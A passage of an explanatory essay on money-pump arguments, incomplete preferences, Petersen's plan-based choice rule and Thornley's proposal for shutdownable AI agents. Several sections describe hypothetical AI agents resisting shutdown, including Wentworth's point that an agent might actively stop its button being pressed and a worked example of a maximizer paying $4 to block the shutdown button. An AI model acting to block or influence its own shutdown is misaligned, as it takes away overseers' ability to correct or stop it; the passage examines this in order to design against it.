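The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also identifies Decision-Tree Separability as the critical assumption. One commenter urged Thornley to ask whether an agent that follows his policy could put its memory to better use. Remembering four offers takes little memory, but an agent with millions of past decisions might use fewer resources by settling its preferences than by keeping track of everything it has turned down. That would be a reason to expect fewer gaps in its preferences, but it wouldn't show that an agent with gaps can be exploited.

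Gustafsson has since acknowledged part of the difference between the two kinds of pump. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) grant that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

### Transitivity without Completeness

Yudkowsky's other money pump also proves less than he needs, because it rules out only cyclic preferences. Mongin's *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) makes the same criticism of the classic argument and discusses Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to extend it to other failures of Transitivity. But Francis and Gustafsson note that this extension assumes Completeness. It therefore doesn't cover Thornley's earlier counterexample, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C.

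A commenter on LessWrong tried to money-pump this agent. The agent first chooses between A and C, and because it has no preference between them, it will sometimes take C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A minus two pennies when it could have had A for free.

Thornley replied that this works only if the agent doesn't foresee the trades. If it does, it will realize that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, so it will choose A. The commenter then changed the case so that choosing A at the start costs a penny. The agent still chooses A, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet if no trades followed C, it would sometimes choose C even when A was free. Adding options after C makes the agent willing to pay a penny to avoid C.

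Thornley agreed that this was weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he denied that the agent pursues a dominated strategy, since it never settles for something worse than it could have had. He is right by the definition in the coherence argument. The commenter thought that paying to remove your own options was close enough to pursuing a dominated strategy to justify keeping Transitivity. Someone else observed that people often do this in negotiations.

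More importantly, he conceded that there is perhaps reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. He had become less convinced that an advanced AI would know its trades in advance, and without that knowledge the two-penny pump seems to work. His policy would not help much against this pump. After passing up A for C, the agent would have to refuse to pay a penny for B because B is worse than A, even though it prefers B to C. This is why his proof has to assume that strict preferences are transitive.

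The concession does less damage to Thornley's case about Completeness. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences can remember what it gave up even if it never knows what choices are coming, so it will still refuse the egg alone after trading away the egg and the dollar. It may end up in a position where every option is worse than something it turned down, but complete preferences don't prevent that either. In Thornley's example, an agent passes up A because it expects a later choice between A- and something better than A. The choice turns out to be between A- and something worse, so it takes A-. Completing its preferences would not have helped, because the mistake was in its beliefs.

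### Lederman's puzzle

Incomplete preferences also face an objection that doesn't involve exploitation. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who likes both marbles and matchsticks but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping her present collection and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping it and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In his Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these two trades she makes, so on average she gains one matchstick and one marble. The question is whether she should prefer playing to keeping what she has.

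A principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance implies that she shouldn't. It requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you prefer at least one of the first gamble's prizes to at least one of the second's. Mira will take home only one of the two prizes, and she doesn't prefer either to what she has.

But Independence, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, leads to the opposite answer. Lederman adds one assumption, that when only marbles or only matchsticks vary, Mira values a gamble at its average. He then starts with a roll of a four-sided die and changes it step by step:

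| Die shows | Fair bet | Improved bet | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |
| 2 | −4 matchsticks | −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 3 | +4 marbles | +4 marbles | −2 matchsticks, +4 marbles |
| 4 | −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −4 marbles | +4 matchsticks, −2 marbles |

The fair bet combines an even gamble on matchsticks with an even gamble on marbles. Mira is indifferent between each gamble and keeping what she has, so by Independence the same is true of the fair bet. The improved bet adds four marbles to one bad result and four matchsticks to the other, so she prefers it to what she has. Results 1 and 4 of the improved bet both give her four matchsticks and differ only in marbles, so she can replace each with their average. She can do the same with results 2 and 3, which both give her four marbles.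 These replacements turn the improved bet into the Hard Game, so she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

One way out is to keep Independence and represent Mira's preferences with a set of utility functions, following Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. She then prefers the Hard Game even though she prefers neither of its prizes. Francis and Gustafsson think this is the right result and illustrate it with a choice between job offers. You can have $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The first offer has more salary and more vacation than the coin flip's averages of $150,000 and 30 days, so you might well prefer it to the flip without preferring it to either of the other two offers alone.

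The other solution is to give up Independence. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. He isn't fully satisfied with either solution, and he thinks the puzzle should make us only somewhat more confident that rational preferences must be complete. His main reason is that if some outcomes are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, it would be odd for rationality to require a preference between them.

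Nobody exploits Mira here. If she declines the Hard Game, she keeps a collection that she doesn't consider worse than either prize, and if she plays, she gets a prize that she doesn't consider worse than her collection. She could lose out if someone offered her both trades outright and she refused each in turn, because the two trades together would certainly give her two more marbles and two more matchsticks. But this is the same problem as Elga's pair of bets, and she can avoid it by planning ahead. Giving up Independence also doesn't expose her to Gustafsson's money pump for that axiom, which assumes that her preferences are complete.

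## Whether agents with incomplete preferences come to act as if they were complete

Thornley's policy protects an agent with preferential gaps by making it remember what it has turned down. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought that this memory would gradually hide the gaps. To an outsider, the agent would seem to assign equal value to whichever options it happened to choose between first. After running long enough, it would have encountered most of the options people might offer it and would act as if its preferences were complete.

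Thornley called these great points and said he was still working out his view. He explained to another commenter how the process would start. Suppose the agent turns down the wedding album and takes the Fabergé egg. From then on it must refuse the album with a photograph missing, as if it preferred the egg to the damaged album. It can still choose either the egg or the complete album, and either the egg or an improved album. But every decision adds to the options it has turned down, and Thornley accepted that a wide enough variety of past decisions would force the agent to act as if its preferences were complete. He added that this might take a very long time, or never happen.

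### What an outside observer can tell

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, went further than Steiner. He argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes that take in information and output decisions, so how an agent stores its preferences is irrelevant. In his view, if an agent's behaviour fits a utility function, its preferences are complete in the only sense that matters, and Wald's theorem applies to it.

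Thornley replied that behaviour alone isn't enough for the coherence argument, which is supposed to predict that an agent will change its behaviour to avoid dominated strategies. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has paid to end up with the flavour it started with, and we should expect it to stop. But if it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got exactly the sequence it wanted. We can't predict whether it will stop until we specify what its preferences are about.

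This is a good reply. If preferences can be about whole sequences of trades, we can assign a utility of 1 to the sequence the agent follows and 0 to all others. Every agent then maximizes utility, and none pursues a dominated strategy. If preferences are about goods, their incompleteness can show up in behaviour even when the agent has a memory. In a later comment, posting as EJT, Thornley described an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for an improved B. Thornley's policy allows all three choices, but no complete ranking of the goods does. This example answers Bushnaq but not Steiner, who was talking about choices between goods after a long history of trades.

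Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took a position closer to Bushnaq's in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). He interprets preferences as dispositions to choose. In a footnote, he says he suspects the money-pump argument for Completeness succeeds if the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley wanted to know whether the AI would actually decide by maximizing expected utility. He doesn't develop the point.

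### Refusing every trade that isn't an improvement

In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that this depends on assuming that such an agent looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless offered something it strictly prefers.

These assumptions cause a problem in the sweetened trade that Thornley used against Wentworth's rule. In that example, an agent that won't swap the egg for the album never gets to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

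Wentworth pictures such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and which makes a trade only if nobody objects. Members who can foresee later trades would do better by making deals, in which each gives way where it loses little and another member gains a lot. A committee that keeps such deals is exchanging one member's goods for another's at some rate, so its preferences have become more complete. Wentworth thinks an agent with incomplete preferences would commit itself to the same deals even without a literal committee inside it.

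Petersen answers that the loss comes from how the agent chooses. Having no preference between the egg and the album doesn't oblige it to keep the egg. If it looks two steps ahead, it can see that the first swap leads to the extra dollar.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen calls his alternative Dynamic Strong Maximality. It applies to plans, where a plan specifies what to do in every situation the agent might reach. At each choice, the agent goes through four steps:

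1. It lists the plans it can still carry out.
2. It crosses out any plan that is worse than another plan on the list, and then any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has crossed out.
3. Among the plans that remain, it crosses out any that was worse than another plan available earlier.
4. It follows any plan that is left.

In Ruth Chang's money pump, the agent has swapped the egg and a dollar for the album, and can now swap the album for the egg alone. At step 2, the agent crosses out nothing, because it has no preference between the album and the egg. At step 3, it crosses out the egg, because it could have kept the egg and the dollar. It therefore keeps the album.

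In the sweetened case, the agent starts with the egg alone. Step 2 crosses out keeping it, because making both swaps would give the agent the egg plus a dollar. The agent may stop at the album or go on to the egg and the dollar, but it always makes the first swap.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His proofs require only that no chain of weak preferences containing a strict preference leads back to where it started, which is a weaker condition than Transitivity.

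When the agent knows exactly what choices are coming, it can reach any outcome that was acceptable at the beginning, and no others. When chance plays a part, the same holds for plans, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen removes this condition for agents that reason by backward induction. He also proves that backward induction isn't enough without step 3. These results hold for any number of choices and options.

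These theorems refute the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must play dominated strategies. They don't guarantee that such an agent will follow Petersen's rule. But an agent advanced enough to notice its losses could presumably adopt the rule instead of completing its preferences.

### How far trammelling can go

Petersen also asks whether his rule makes the agent act more and more as if its preferences were complete. He calls this trammelling, and he measures it by whether repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent is permitted to take. He argues conceptually, without proving a theorem, that if the agent knows what choices it might face, repeated choice rules out no options beyond those already ruled out by its initial choice of a plan.

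He does prove theorems about agents that face choices they never imagined. There is no trammelling if the new choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about, but new outcomes can cause some. Suppose the agent thinks it has a single choice between the album and the egg plus a dollar, and it takes the album. Then someone unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent will refuse, because it would end up with just the egg when it could have had the egg and the dollar. It has no preference between the album and the egg, but its choice between them is now fixed.

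Petersen sorts outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but can't compare outcomes from different classes. He proves that the agent's choice between the best outcomes of the different classes remains arbitrary, however many choices it has faced. The proof assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events.

This is a weak guarantee. If there are a hundred grades of egg and a hundred grades of album, the agent starts with 10,000 gaps, and the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the best egg and the best album survives. That gap is still real, because if an even better egg becomes available, the choice between it and the best album is also arbitrary, whereas an indifferent agent would take the better egg.

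The theorem also doesn't cover the most familiar gaps. Most people who can't decide between the egg and the album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars. The egg plus a million dollars is then comparable with both the egg and the album, but the egg and the album still aren't comparable with each other, so Petersen's classes don't exist here. His bound is most useful for gaps that no improvement could close.

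### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth replied under Petersen's post that the rule only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. He said that once the agent has somehow picked one of the permitted plans, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, and the plans it might have picked instead make no difference to what it does. If it happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, he said, the agent will actively stop people from pressing the button.

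Petersen had anticipated something like this with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay all along. He gave Wentworth a similar argument about an agent that can have the egg, the egg plus a dollar or the album, and takes the album. Given the same choice again, the agent might take the egg plus a dollar, so it doesn't strictly prefer the album. Nor is it indifferent between the two, since it might still take the egg plus a dollar if an improved album were added to the choice.

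The example of money and sentiment from an earlier section helps to settle who is right. The agent can have 4 units of money or 5 of sentiment if it rains, and 5 of money or 4 of sentiment if it's dry. Suppose it also thinks that rain has a probability of 1/2. It then has four plans:

| If it rains | If it's dry | Average money | Average sentiment | Worth of a unit of money, in units of sentiment |
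|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 4.5 | 0 | At least 1.25 |
| Sentiment | Sentiment | 0 | 4.5 | At most 0.8 |
| Sentiment | Money | 2.5 | 2.5 | Between 0.8 and 1.25 |
| Money | Sentiment | 2 | 2 | No single value fits |

The last column gives the exchange rates that would make each plan the best one. The plan in the bottom row is the only one that fits no exchange rate, and the agent crosses it out because the plan above it yields more of both goods on average. Whichever of the other three it picks, it will act as if it had a fixed exchange rate. (With other probabilities, this is guaranteed only if the agent can also choose between plans at random.)

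Wentworth is right about what the agent does once it has a plan. If it could foresee its whole life, a single plan would cover everything it did, and someone watching it might never find a gap in its preferences. Petersen is right that nobody could have predicted the exchange rate, and that a copy of the same agent might settle on a different one. This concedes more to the coherence argument than Petersen's language suggests. If the agent's preferences include what it would have been willing to do, the agent can't be represented as maximizing expected utility. But someone who only wants to predict that an advanced AI will pursue some consistent goal has most of what they need.

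Wentworth then clarified his question. A shutdownable agent should spend nothing to get its button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but should still spend resources to get better results in either case. He observed that an ordinary expected utility maximizer can't behave this way. If agents that follow Petersen's rule could, without limits on their abilities or environment, they would get around what he considers the main barrier.

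Petersen hadn't proved that they could, and his rule alone doesn't ensure it. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album may also have one between the egg and the album less a dollar. The rule then lets it pay a dollar to exchange the egg for the album if it can't get the album for free. Another commenter pointed out that the sweetened trade is also a problem. Suppose the egg stands for a situation where the button is unpressed, and the album for one where it is pressed. An agent that can reach a better unpressed situation through a pressed one will always leave its present situation, so it acts to influence the button. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal has other conditions to deal with shutdown, but he hadn't yet worked out how they combine with his rule.

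### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, August 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that moves through a series of states. At each step, the agent's state and action determine the next state, with no uncertainty. Only the final state has value. The theorem identifies the policies that can be optimal only if all final states are equally valuable.

Their example is an agent that can move from any state to any other, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could have gone to the hall, and if it starts in the hall, it stays there too. For this to be optimal, each room must be at least as good as the other. The same is true of every other pair of rooms, so all of them must have the same value.

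The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose that, at a given time, the policy picks X over Y from one state and Y over X from another. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal values, so the final states it reaches from them must too. The policies in question are exactly those for which such equalities link all the final states.

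Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer the objection that anything can count as a utility maximizer. The objection holds if rewards along the way are unrestricted, because we can reward whatever the agent does, but it fails if only the final state matters. They agree with Thornley, who replied to Bushnaq that claims about coherence have content only once we say what the agent's preferences are about.

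This is a coherence theorem in the loose sense but not in Thornley's strict sense. Its setting has no uncertainty, so it doesn't involve expected utility, and the authors acknowledge that the proof would fail if there were uncertainty about the current state. It also assumes Completeness, because it evaluates every policy by assigning one number to each final state.

Suppose an agent with a gap in its preferences has three possible final states: the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album. From some starting points it can reach only the egg or the album, and from others only the egg plus a dollar or the album. In both cases it takes the album from some starting points and the alternative from others. If it can reach both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, it never takes the egg without the dollar. This policy is optimal only if all three final states have equal value, so the theorem groups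 it with the policy of never moving. But the agent never ends up with one thing when it could have had another that it prefers.

### Whether exploitation matters enough

Wentworth and Lorell also wanted to answer the objection that nobody will really try to money-pump an AI. They consider it beside the point because their theorem involves no trades and no adversary. Bales gives the objection more weight. He argues that the coherence argument fails first at Continuity, because the closest thing to a money pump for that axiom shows only that an agent will pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may be strange but isn't a guaranteed loss.

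Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every possible form of exploitation. Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. Presumably the cycles seldom do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for them. An AI loses nothing from exploitation that remains hypothetical, and a swindler has easier methods than a money pump, such as lying. Making preferences fit the axioms also takes effort that could instead improve the AI's knowledge of, say, the stock market. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI toward approximate expected utility maximization, mainly in situations it is likely to meet.

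If this is right, the pressure on agents with preferential gaps should be even weaker. Bales weighs what an agent loses by being exploited against what it gives up to avoid exploitation, and an agent that follows Petersen's rule can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences.

### Building agents with gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using preferential gaps to keep AI shutdownable, by training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent might prefer earning more money to earning less in a life of a given length, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however much money either brings. No improvement can close these gaps, so Petersen's bound applies to them.

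Thornley defines preferences by behaviour here. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He criticizes the alternative rule of keeping what you have because some choices have no obvious status quo. His definition also suggests a training method. The agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it learns to choose among lengths at random.

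His answer to money pumps is still that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Writing as EJT, he had pointed out that this is easier for an agent with incomplete preferences than for one with circular preferences. To stick to its plan, the agent with circular preferences must at some point choose something it likes less, while the agent with incomplete preferences uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither.

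Thornley used to call his idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. He now calls that a terrible name, partly because the agents' preferences are complete when the agents are in use. In practice, any option leaves some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, so the agent never has to choose between a certainly short life and a certainly long one. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

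For example, suppose an agent earns its user $10 if people shut it down early and $30 if they shut it down late, and the chance of a late shutdown is 20 percent. For $4, the agent can block the shutdown button and raise that chance to 90 percent. Leaving the button alone yields $14 on average and blocking it yields $24 after the $4, so an ordinary maximizer of expected money will block it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Blocking yields $6 instead of $10 if shutdown comes early, and $26 instead of $30 if it comes late, so this agent leaves the button alone.

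This partly answers Wentworth. If the agent acts as if its preferences were complete, it does so in a way that Thornley chose, and it strictly prefers not to give something up to resist shutdown. But the example works only because the agent has to give something up to block the button. If it didn't, it would have no reason to refuse to block it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a broader case for incomplete preferences in safe AI.

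In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to how much agents with incomplete preferences can lose. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents with Thornley's method to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad points out that such an agent will keep choosing the short run about half the time, even if a longer run offers far more coins. An ordinary agent would extend the run and collect them. The loss has no upper limit, because the designer of the grid can put any number of coins within reach of the longer run.

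The agent loses nothing by its own preferences when it picks the short run, so picking it isn't a dominated strategy. The people who wanted the coins do lose, which gives developers a reason to train such preference gaps out of their agents, even if the agents have no reason to remove them.
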